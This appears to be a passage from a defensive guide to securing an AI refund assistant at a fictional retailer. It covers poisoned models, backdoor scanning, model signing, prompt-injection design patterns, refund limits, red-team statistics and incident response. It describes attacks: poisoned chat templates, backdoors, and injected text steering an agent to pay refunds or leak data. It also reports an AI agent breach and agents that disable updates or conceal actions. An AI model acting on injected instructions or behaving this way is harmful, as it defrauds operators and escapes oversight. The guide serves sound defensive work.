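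Chatting with the first two models did no harm unless the user ran the suggested command. In *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 writes that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. 黃 also warns that safetensors models rely on separate settings files, which attackers can alter in the same way. Reading the template would have exposed the attack. Staying on an earlier version would have kept out the dangerous command but not the hidden program.

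In the third incident, in July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's own servers and gave the intruder access to internal systems and passwords. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that an AI agent system carried out the whole attack. OpenAI later found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Its published software packages were also clean, according to 24tv.ua's *Уперше в світі*, a Ukrainian report.

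Hugging Face could have limited the damage by processing uploaded datasets on machines that held no useful passwords. Its users had no control over that, and could have protected themselves against altered files only by checking something the host could not change, such as a signature made with the publisher's own key.

### How signing works

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who released a model and that nobody has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a free tool for this called Model Signing. It works roughly as follows:

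1. The publisher's copy of the tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings and chat template.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list.
3. The publisher signs the list, either with a long-term key or through Sigstore, a free signing service.
4. The publisher releases the signature along with the model.
5. The user's copy of the tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher.
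6. If any check fails, the user's software refuses to load the model.

With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a signing key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. Sigstore then records the signing in a public log called Rekor. OpenSSF (2025) describes the log as append-only, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If a company finds a signature in its name that it didn't make, it knows that someone has misused its account.

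The user has to decide in advance whose signature to expect. Whoever copied the Privacy Filter could have validly signed the fake under their own account, and a tool that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted it.

ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, but does not require signatures. A hash on the same page as the download gives little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. If the retailer's base model has no signature, the engineers can look for the hash on the developer's own website. They should at least record the hashes of their first download so they can detect later changes. They also need to sign their fine-tuned weights, since the developer's signature covers only the original files.

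SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a record of how a file was built. At its first build level, the publisher provides the record, which states what went into the build and which system ran it. At the second level, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from them. A user can then check that a library came from its public source code and not from an intruder's computer.

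A training run could produce a similar record, listing the hashes of the dataset, the training code and the starting model. This record would be harder to confirm, because repeating a large training run is expensive and may not give identical weights.

Neither a signature nor a build record proves that a model is safe. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the result, every check will succeed and the model will still contain the backdoor.

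### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Booth and colleagues give high priority to scanning all models for backdoors (PW.7.2), but do not say how. Trying possible triggers at random is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Ordinary benchmarks do not help either, as Souly's fine-tuning experiment showed.

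Researchers therefore look for indirect signs. Some search mathematically for a short input that causes an unusually large change in a model's answers. Others examine the model's internal activity, or compare a suspect model with one they trust. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner based on the finding that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests them as possible triggers. It needs access to the weights, which the retailer has, and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

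Such a scanner would have more difficulty finding a backdoor that made the retailer's assistant more generous with refunds but varied the wording each time. The scanner is worth running if the engineers have a day to spare, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The choice of publisher and the daily refund limit protect the retailer more.

### A bill of materials for the assistant

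An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. When someone announces a flaw in a library or a poisoned dataset, the team can search the list instead of relying on memory. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them, and a bill of materials can provide much of it. The fictional retailer's list might begin like this:

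| Component | Supplier | Version and integrity | Made from | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, settings and chat template | Outside developer | Exact repository version; signature checked | Web text | Developer does not list its training data |
| Support tickets | Customer service | Version 3; hash recorded | Ticket archive | Some tickets have no order number |
| Fine-tuned weights | Retailer's team | Version 7; signed by the team | Base model and tickets, version 3 | May have memorised personal details |
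| Model-serving library | Open-source maintainers | Exact version and hash | 60 other packages, listed separately | Nobody has reviewed most of these packages |
| Search index | Retailer's team | Date of the nightly build | Help pages | Contents change every night |

The "made from" column is the most useful in an emergency. If the data engineer finds poisoned data in version 3 of the tickets, the table shows that version 7 of the weights needs replacing.

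The two dominant formats are OWASP's CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX. CycloneDX began as a security format, and since version 1.5 (2023) it has had fields for a model's training data, performance and limitations. SPDX was originally for recording software licences. Version 3.0 (2024) added separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets, which suits a company that reuses one dataset in many models. Either format would work for the retailer, so the team should choose whichever its existing build tools can produce.

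Governments have mostly defined the minimum contents of a bill of materials for ordinary software. A US list from 2021 includes each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. In August 2025, CISA proposed an update that would add hashes and licences, among other things. A bill of materials could meet both lists without mentioning training data. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have begun work on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. OpenSSF notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes software bills of materials a legal requirement. This will probably improve bills of materials for libraries sooner than those for models.

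A bill of materials can only be as complete as the information publishers provide. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards (the description pages that accompany models) on Hugging Face. Publishers filled in the training section most consistently but often left out evaluation results and limitations. Automatic records also have gaps. Of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of using pickle, 1,266 had no valid scan result on the site. The retailer should write "unknown" in any empty field so that nobody mistakes missing information for a clean record.

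### An intake procedure

Under PW.4.4, Booth and colleagues tell teams to verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired components, then scan and test them before use. ETSI also requires a risk assessment for each external component. One of the retailer's machine-learning engineers can do all this in a fixed order:

1. Find the repository through the developer's own website. Record the account, the exact version and the reason for choosing the model.
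2. Download only the weights, settings and chat template, to a machine that holds no keys or customer data.
3. Verify the signature against the expected publisher, or compare the hashes with a second source.
4. Scan every file.
5. Read the settings and template, looking for instructions that have nothing to do with formatting a conversation.
6. Load the model with code from the repository disabled. Run the supervisors' 300 test questions and repeat some of the developer's published tests. ETSI requires teams to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
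7. Add the model to the registry and the bill of materials. Production may load models only from the registry.

Libraries need a shorter version of the same routine, and a build tool can do most of it automatically. Third-party tools for agents need more checks because they can take actions as well as run code.

Few models will pass every step with complete paperwork, so the team should agree in advance which gaps it will tolerate.

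| Problem | Decision |
|---|---|
| The engineer cannot confirm who published the model | Reject |
| The model needs pickle or code from the repository to load | Reject |
| A scanner raises an alarm or cannot read a file | Keep the model isolated until someone explains why; otherwise reject |
| Test results are much worse than the published ones | Keep the model isolated and ask the developer |
| There is no signature, but the hashes match a second source | Accept and record the gap |
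| The developer does not describe the training data | Accept only with a written justification, a risk assessment and a control that limits the damage |

The last row follows ETSI's principle 7. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier offers the component. The retailer could not use that justification for a general language model, but it might argue that no suitable alternative has better documentation of its data. The daily cap on refunds is the control that limits the damage, so the team would have to reconsider its decision if the retailer removed the cap.

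A new version of the base model goes through the whole procedure again, even if it comes from a publisher the team already trusts. The template attack in November reached users through an update. The engineers should keep the old version in the registry until the new one has passed, so they are never under pressure to approve an update just to keep the assistant running.

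## Building applications and agents on language models

Once the base model has passed its checks, the retailer's application developers connect it to the help pages, the order records and the refund tool. From then on, text written by strangers can influence a program that issues refunds. A language model can't reliably separate the developers' instructions from the data it reads, so the developers have to build that separation into the software around it.

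### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

SQL injection has a complete fix, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have one. He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its high privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who is asking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

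Some researchers hope to solve the problem by training models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Application developers can help by marking which text is data, for instance with XML tags. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language-model applications, told the security company ReversingLabs that models are getting better at resisting manipulation but attackers' techniques are improving faster. He gave no figures. Research on image classifiers is a discouraging precedent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that images crafted to fool them remain an open problem after more than a decade.

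Filters that look for attacks have a similar weakness, since many are themselves models that an attacker can fool. *ActGuard* (2026) compared several defences and found that three such filters either missed attacks or removed information the agent needed. David C is also wary of blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

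The case for system design is stronger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe careful design can keep a system secure even if its model is vulnerable. *PlanGuard* (2026) tests one such design, in which a planner isolated from outside text works out which actions the user's request needs, and the system checks the agent's actions against that plan. No attack in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded. However, the developers tested their own defence, and a benchmark cannot show what an attacker who has studied the defence would try. *AgentSys* (2026) tested another defence on the AgentDojo benchmark, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, but the default setting used only one standard type of attack.

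These researchers disagree with David C less than it seems, because he also recommends controls outside the model. Such controls can make it impossible for an injected instruction to use a forbidden tool, but the instruction can still change what the assistant tells a customer. Many are also designed for an honest user and an attack that comes from a document, whereas the retailer's most likely attacker is the customer, who can lie about a broken parcel without using prompt injection.

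### Design choices, in order

Some tasks do not need a model. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it. The retailer could handle most refunds with a web form that has a menu of reasons. It keeps the form as a fallback but also lets the assistant request refunds, because many customers explain their problem in the chat first.

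The developers then decide which data the model may read. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The retailer's assistant should see the help pages, without customers' comments, and only the signed-in customer's orders. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover any hidden text given to a model, so the system prompt should contain no keys or fraud thresholds.

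OWASP recommends giving a model as few tools as possible, each with the fewest functions and permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The retailer's model can request a refund for an order but cannot send money to an account of its choice. Larry Maccherone, a software company founder, objected to this approach in comments to ReversingLabs. He argues that an agent with little freedom cannot find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it anew each time. His objection has some force for an agent that maintains software, but little for a refund tool, because every action the tool takes is a payment that ordinary code can check.

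When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C recommends this rule, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A signed-in customer may see their own orders and ask for a refund, so the assistant may do the same on their behalf. The chat application must take the customer's identity from the login session, never from the model's output, or one customer could pose as another. An anonymous commenter has no privileges, so a model that has read an anonymous comment should not be able to call the refund tool.

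ASD's ACSC and its partners say every agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials. They also say the system should check permissions on each request, because an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up.

Ordinary code should treat whatever the model produces as untrusted input to the next component. Task PW.5.1 in the guide by Booth and colleagues recommends logging, analysing and validating all inputs and outputs, then cleaning or dropping those with problems. It also recommends encoding them so they cannot run as unauthorised code. The retailer's developers have to apply this wherever the output goes:

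- *To the customer's browser.* The chat application encodes the answer so that any program code in it appears as harmless text. It also removes images and links to outside sites. Some browsers and chat windows fetch an image automatically, and an attacker could have the model put a customer's address in the image's web address.
- *To the order database.* The application sends the model's search terms separately from the database command, which prevents SQL injection.
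- *To the refund tool.* The tool accepts only an order number in the right format, an amount of up to £100 and a reason from a fixed list. It rejects anything else and does not try to guess what the model meant.

A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious harm. Under the joint guidance, designers or operators decide which actions these are, never the agent. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. The retailer's reviewers should therefore see the order, the delivery record and the customer's own words, but not the model's argument for paying.

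The last choice is what to log. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Failed calls are especially useful because an attacker will probably need several attempts. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to have no write access to logs, and warn that long, repetitive logs are hard to search. The retailer could keep a short, separate log of refund requests, showing the order, the decision and any failed check, and alert the operations engineer when one account is refused ten refunds in an hour.

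### Patterns that limit the damage

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six patterns, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
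| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Ask for the wrong action on the list | Reacting to what an action returns |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email, or attack through the user's own request | Changing the plan |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no; code or another model combines the answers | Get one document misclassified | Passing on free text |
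| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Supply a false value | Choosing the next step from what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted data | Corrupt the data the program handles | Improvising while the program runs |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has chosen an action | Influence the choice of action | Referring back to the message |

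The dual-model pattern would suit the retailer if it later let the assistant handle complaints sent by email. The first model, which has the tools, calls the second to find the order number in an email. Ordinary code checks that the result is a number of the right length and stores it under a label. The first model then calls the refund tool with that label, without receiving the email or the number. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the model that has no tools. The sender could still give someone else's order number, so the refund tool has to check who owns the order.

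For customer-service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation patterns. A retailer's model could choose between answering from a help page, showing an order, requesting a refund and passing the customer to a member of staff. The application would confirm refunds with a fixed message, so customers couldn't manipulate the model into promising one. Customers with two problems might have to ask twice, and those with an unusual problem would have to wait for a member of staff.

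Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much such restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness. *PlanGuard* reports a negligible false positive rate, meaning that its system rarely blocked a legitimate action. *ActGuard* used a different benchmark, AgentDyn, in which agents have to change course as they learn more, and found that restricting tools too early may block actions the agent legitimately needs later. Its own system audits each action just before it runs. The paper reports that this kept successful attacks rare with three different models, while agents remained nearly as useful as when they were not under attack.

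Both findings could be right, because a fixed plan barely limits an agent when the steps are predictable. A refund takes the same few steps every time, but an agent investigating a software fault cannot know at the start which tools it will need. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, proposes an architecture for such general-purpose agents, with separate components to write a plan and policy, approve them, carry out the plan and enforce the policy. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models.

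### What each refund control is worth

The figures in this example are invented. On an ordinary day, 16 honest customers ask for refunds averaging £25, or £400 in total. A fraudster writes a script that makes 500 requests an hour from 25 customer accounts, each with two refundable orders of £60. A member of staff takes three minutes to review a request and wrongly approves one fraudulent request in 20.

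The £100 cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. If it is the only control, 500 fraudulent refunds an hour would cost £50,000. The retailer's threat table put the damage from undeserved refunds at about £10,000, which this attack would reach in 12 minutes.

An entitlement check is a few lines of ordinary code that check whether the customer is owed the money. The refund tool looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to the signed-in customer, is recent enough to refund and has not already been refunded. The tool takes the amount from the order record and refunds it to the card used for the payment. The fraudster can now claim only on the 50 real orders, so the loss is at most 50 × £60 = £3,000.

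The check cannot establish whether a parcel arrived broken. The retailer could wait until its warehouse has scanned the returned item, but then every honest customer would wait for days, and a customer whose parcel never arrived would have nothing to return. Even the basic check rejects some honest people, such as those who received the item as a gift. If it rejects one customer in 16, the retailer needs someone to handle about one such case a day.

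A daily limit of £500 on automatic refunds caps losses even if the fraudster finds a flaw in the entitlement check. Without that check, the script would use up the limit in 36 seconds with five refunds of £100. An ordinary day's £400 of refunds fits within the limit, but if 60 customers ask for refunds after Christmas, 40 of their requests will exceed it. The fraudster can also shut out honest customers by using up the limit every morning. Because many requests may arrive at once, the tool should reserve the money before it pays. If it pays first and updates the day's total afterwards, dozens of requests could be approved against the same out-of-date total.

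Staff could instead review every refund request. One reviewer handles 20 requests an hour and wrongly approves one of them, so the fraudster gets £100 an hour, or £800 in an eight-hour day. On an ordinary day, the reviews take 48 minutes, and customers who write in the evening wait until morning. During the attack, each hour of fraudulent requests takes 25 hours to review, and honest customers wait in the same queue.

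| Control added to the £100 cap | Loss in the first hour | Loss in the first day | Effect on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £50,000 | £1.2 million | None |
| Entitlement check | £3,000 | £3,000 | About one in 16 waits for staff |
| Daily limit, with later requests refused | £500 | £500 | None on an ordinary day; almost everyone refused during an attack |
| Staff approve every refund | £100 | £800 | Everyone waits, possibly for days during an attack |
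| Entitlement check and daily limit, with staff reviewing the rest | £540 | About £600 | About one in 16 waits on an ordinary day; almost everyone waits a few hours during an attack |

With all three controls, the tool automatically pays eight of the fraudster's claims, worth £480, because a ninth would exceed the limit. The other 42 go to staff, who spend about two hours reviewing them and wrongly approve about two. The tool has to keep a record of the claims that staff refuse, or the fraudster could resubmit them the next morning, when the limit resets.

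With the daily limit alone, the retailer loses slightly less money but turns honest customers away. It would also keep losing £500 every day, because the fraudster would not need real orders. The combination is the better choice unless the retailer has nobody to review the queue.

### The joint guidance on agents

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. The agencies that wrote it divide the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate them with scenarios:

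- *Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.
- *Design and configuration risks* come from insecure choices when setting up the system. A customer-support agent relies on old permission checks, so an attacker who controls its scheduling component can reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
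- *Behaviour risks* arise when an agent acts in ways its designers did not intend. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structural risks* come from the connections between agents, tools and data. A small fault makes several agents keep passing work to each other until the system runs short of resources, and some then accept others' invented results as true.
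- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can establish why something happened. If several agents share the work of approving a payment and keep separate logs, investigators may not find out which one made the mistake.

The advice follows four phases. During design, ASD's ACSC and its partners want developers to define what the agent may do, give it its own identity and build in points where a person can intervene. During development, teams should test the agent in an isolated environment, keep a list of approved tools and prepare a way to return to an earlier version.

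At deployment, the agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy, then extending both gradually. An agent that is uncertain should stop and ask a person. Once the agent is running, they expect continuous monitoring, human approval for high-impact actions and fresh permission checks. The retailer could have staff approve every refund in the first month, then allow automatic refunds of up to £500 a day if few requests were wrong.

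The retailer has to judge whether paying refunds is a low-risk task. It is not if the £100 cap is the only control, but with the combined controls a day's loss is about £600, and the team can reasonably argue that the task is low-risk.

The guidance is hard for a small team to apply in full, because it contains well over 100 recommendations and does not rank them. Some are unrealistic for a team of eight, such as requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The agencies also recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. If that agent is a language model and reads the same text as the first, the same attack may work on both, so it should only supplement the checks in ordinary code.

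### Reviewing the design with the OWASP lists

OWASP publishes one list for models used as components of an application and another for agents that take actions. The retailer's assistant is both, so its developers need both lists. The 2026 edition of the first list replaced the 2025 edition in August and renumbered eight entries. The rows below pair entries by number, not by subject.

| No. | Language-model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) |
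|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Goal hijack: hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse, for example through leaked credentials |
| 4 | Supply chain | Supply-chain vulnerabilities in tools and other components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
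| 6 | Unbounded consumption of computing power | Memory and context poisoning: false information affects later sessions |
| 7 | Misinformation that people or programs act on | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure: leaks of the system prompt or other hidden text | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the index that finds text for the model | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
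| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents that conceal their actions or pursue their own aims |

OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking in its language-model list on a vote by practitioners and a quarter on incident data. Earlier editions relied entirely on expert judgement. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them by type.

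Prompt injection ranked first because of the vote. On incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the data would look the same if practitioners overestimated the risk or the databases recorded it badly. Misinformation, by contrast, received few votes but had many incidents.

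The evidence for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is more consistent. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. This supports working on permissions and the refund limits before buying another filter.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe a different process for the agentic list, in which hundreds of people contributed and a board of experts reviewed the result. They give an example incident for most entries but describe no vote or scoring formula, so teams should treat the entry numbers as labels, not as a measured order of importance.

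A team reviewing its own design can ignore the rankings. The retailer's developers should go through all 20 entries and write down which component each one affects and which control covers it, or why it does not apply. Insecure communication between agents does not apply, because the retailer has only one agent. Unbounded consumption does apply, and none of the refund controls would prevent it. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Limiting chat messages is therefore not enough. The developers also need to cap the computing power each customer can use in a day and the number of tool calls in one conversation.

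## Testing, release and response to faults

The OWASP review gives the retailer a list of controls that should work. The tester must check whether they do, and the product manager must then decide whether the results are good enough for customers. NCSC and CISA expect providers to release a system only after a security evaluation such as benchmarking or red teaming (attacking a system with permission, as an adversary would). ETSI requires developers to test before release and operators to test before deployment. The retailer is both developer and operator, so one set of tests can meet both requirements, provided it covers the whole running system as well as the model.

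### What each kind of test can find

Booth and colleagues list several forms of testing under task PW.8.1. The retailer's tester could combine them with the model scans the team already runs:

| Test | At the retailer | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and integration tests | Send the refund tool two £60 claims at once when only £60 of the daily limit remains | Mistakes in ordinary code | Cases the programmers did not think of |
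| Penetration test | A specialist tries to reach the refund tool and the logs from the company network | Missing permission checks, outdated software | False rules the model has learned |
| Scan of the model | Scan each new set of weights and its loading code | Hidden programs, known flaws in libraries | Most backdoors |
| Use-case tests | Ask the supervisors' 300 questions about the returns policy | Wrong answers to ordinary questions | Behaviour that appears only under attack |
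| Adversarial tests | Run a fixed collection of known attacks automatically | Old weaknesses that return after an update | New attacks |
| Red teaming | Two people spend a week trying to get money or personal data by any route | Small weaknesses that are harmful in combination | Whatever they lack the time or skill to try |

Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests where possible, so that the team can rerun them after each change to see whether anything has broken. The retailer can automate all of its tests except the penetration test and the red teaming.

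People who built a system tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. ETSI therefore recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system. It doesn't require them, perhaps because small companies would struggle to pay. The retailer could hire an outside specialist for three days before the first release and ask a developer from another department to help with later ones. That developer would be independent but might know little about language models, so the specialist should supply examples of attacks.

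ETSI also recommends checking whether a model's answers let users work out private training data or give users unintended influence. The retailer's tester can type the opening words of old tickets and see whether the assistant completes them with someone's address.

### When to test again

Booth and colleagues tell teams in task PW.8.2 to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new source of data. ETSI says developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. NCSC and CISA point out that changing a prompt can also alter a system's behaviour.

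None of the three defines a major update, so the retailer has to. It repeats every test when a change to the model, tools or text sources requires a full threat review. After rewording the system prompt, it runs only the automated tests, which take about 20 minutes. New help pages arrive every night from a source the team has already tested, so they don't trigger any tests.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

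Suppose the tester makes 300 attempts to extract a customer's personal details and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The tester can work out how large *p* could be before such a clean result became unlikely, meaning that it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

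The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

A 1% success rate sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A clean run of 300 tests is thus compatible with a system that a patient customer could probably defeat in an evening. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests, assuming that the true rate is as high as the upper bound. The last column matches an hour of the refund fraudster's script.

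| Tests without a success | Upper bound on the rate | At least one success in 100 attacks | At least one success in 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 1.6%. The team should fix the weakness and then run a fresh set of attacks, rather than block that one wording and report the other 299 attempts as a clean result.

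The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester used 30 wordings ten times each, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than 30 would, which would put the bound near 9.5%. Repetition is still useful, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In tests that NIST published in January 2025, repeating attacks on an agent raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had a 57% chance of success each time, two attempts would have been enough to pass 80%. Some attacks probably worked almost every time and others hardly ever, so an average can hide the most important one. The retailer should report separate results for refunds, personal data and misleading answers.

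Both the 1% and the 63% are unreliable against attackers who adapt. These attackers learn from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt has a better chance than their first, and 63% is too low. The 1% bound applies only to attacks like the tester's, and a determined attacker will look for a different kind. If an assistant always resists 999 kinds of request and always gives in to one other, a tester who tries 300 of the 1,000 kinds at random has a 70% chance of missing the one that works, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. Recent evaluations have found that defences which withstand a fixed set of known attacks can fail against attacks designed for them. These evaluations include *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) and work by NIST.

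Red teamers should know which controls the system has and have enough time to adjust their attacks. Their report should describe what they achieved and how long it took, rather than give a percentage, which would mean little.

To test the refund limits, the tester can leave out the model and send the refund tool every sort of request that a fully compromised model could send. If the tool never pays more than £500 in a day without staff approval, it doesn't matter for automatic refunds how often an attacker can fool the model. The attacker's success rate still matters for personal data that the model has memorised, because no such limit protects it.

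### The release decision

The team should write its release criteria before it sees any results, because under deadline pressure it could talk itself into accepting almost any score. The thresholds below are invented, like the retailer's other figures.

| Criterion | Threshold | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | All tests pass, and no serious known flaw is open to outsiders | Application developer |
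| Answers | At least 285 of the 300 policy questions correct, with no false promise of money | Tester |
| Attacks | No request gets past the refund limits, and 300 attempts to extract personal details all fail | Tester |
| Integrity | The signature on the production weights matches the version tested | Operations engineer |
| Known limits | Customers can read what the assistant may get wrong | Product manager |
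| Way back | The previous version is running again within 30 minutes in a rehearsal | Operations engineer |

The product manager is responsible for the release decision and signs it. The tester signs the results, so that nobody can change them afterwards to look better. If the product manager releases the assistant despite a failed criterion, the record should give the reason and a date by which the team will fix the problem.

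NCSC and CISA advise developers to compute and share hashes or signatures as soon as a model is trained. Booth and colleagues extend this advice to the model's documentation and to later changes. The retailer doesn't distribute its weights, so it only needs to share signatures within the company.

ETSI requires operators to tell end-users about a system's limitations and how it may fail. The retailer could state in the chat window that the assistant sometimes describes the returns policy wrongly, and link to the policy.

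ETSI only recommends that teams be able to restore a known good state, and Booth and colleagues give archiving a release low priority. That priority seems too low for a team whose assistant pays out money. Old weights may not work with a new system prompt or library, so the operations engineer has to keep each release's weights, prompt and libraries together and practise restoring them.

### Receiving reports and watching the system

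Customers and security researchers will find faults that the tests missed. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, and NCSC and CISA want organisations to give researchers permission to look for flaws and report them. The retailer's policy could give an email address for reports, allow researchers to test the assistant from their own accounts, and tell them to stop if they see anyone else's data.

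Many AI companies have no such policy. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. When policies dealt with AI faults, they put model extraction in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaks only 27% and hallucinations (false statements by a model) 17%. Yet most publicly recorded incidents concerned harmful or false content. The retailer should accept reports of false answers, because an invented returns rule can cost it money.

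A single bad answer is weak evidence about a model. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) argue that reports of flaws in machine-learning models, unlike reports about ordinary software, must meet a threshold of statistical validity. Customers can't be expected to meet it, so a retailer should ask them only for the time and text of the conversation, then have a tester repeat the question many times.

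Monitoring can reveal faults that nobody reports. NCSC and CISA tell operators to look for sudden and gradual changes in behaviour. The operations engineer could plot the daily number of refund requests, refused tool calls and chats passed to staff, and run 20 of the policy questions every morning. There are few established methods for monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of research, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor.

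ETSI also requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan, and requires organisations to test them. The retailer's plan fits on one page:

- *Triage.* The operations engineer acknowledges each report within a working day and ranks it by possible harm. Personal data and payments come first.
- *Containment.* Anyone on the team may switch off the refund tool or the whole assistant without asking. Customers then use the web form.
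- *Rollback.* The team returns to the last version that does not have the fault.
- *Repair.* The owner of the faulty component corrects it, and the tester repeats the tests.

Letting anyone switch off the assistant will cause some unnecessary interruptions, but falling back on web forms for a few hours does the retailer much less harm than a leak that continues overnight because the product manager is asleep.

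### Why faults in weights take longer to repair

This example compares two faults at the retailer. In one, the refund tool's code fails to check who owns an order. In the other, the model has learned a false returns rule. The times are invented but plausible for a team of this size.

| Step | Missing check in the code | False rule in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Read the code: one hour | Compare 40,000 tickets with the real policy: two days |
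| Repair | Add the check: one hour | Correct the tickets and train again: one day |
| Test | Run the tool's tests and a new one: one hour | Repeat every test: three days |
| Result | The tool checks ownership every time | The rule appears in fewer than a measured share of answers |

Testing takes longest because retraining can change any answer, including those that were right before. The 300 attacks that failed on the old weights may work on the new ones, so they have to be repeated.

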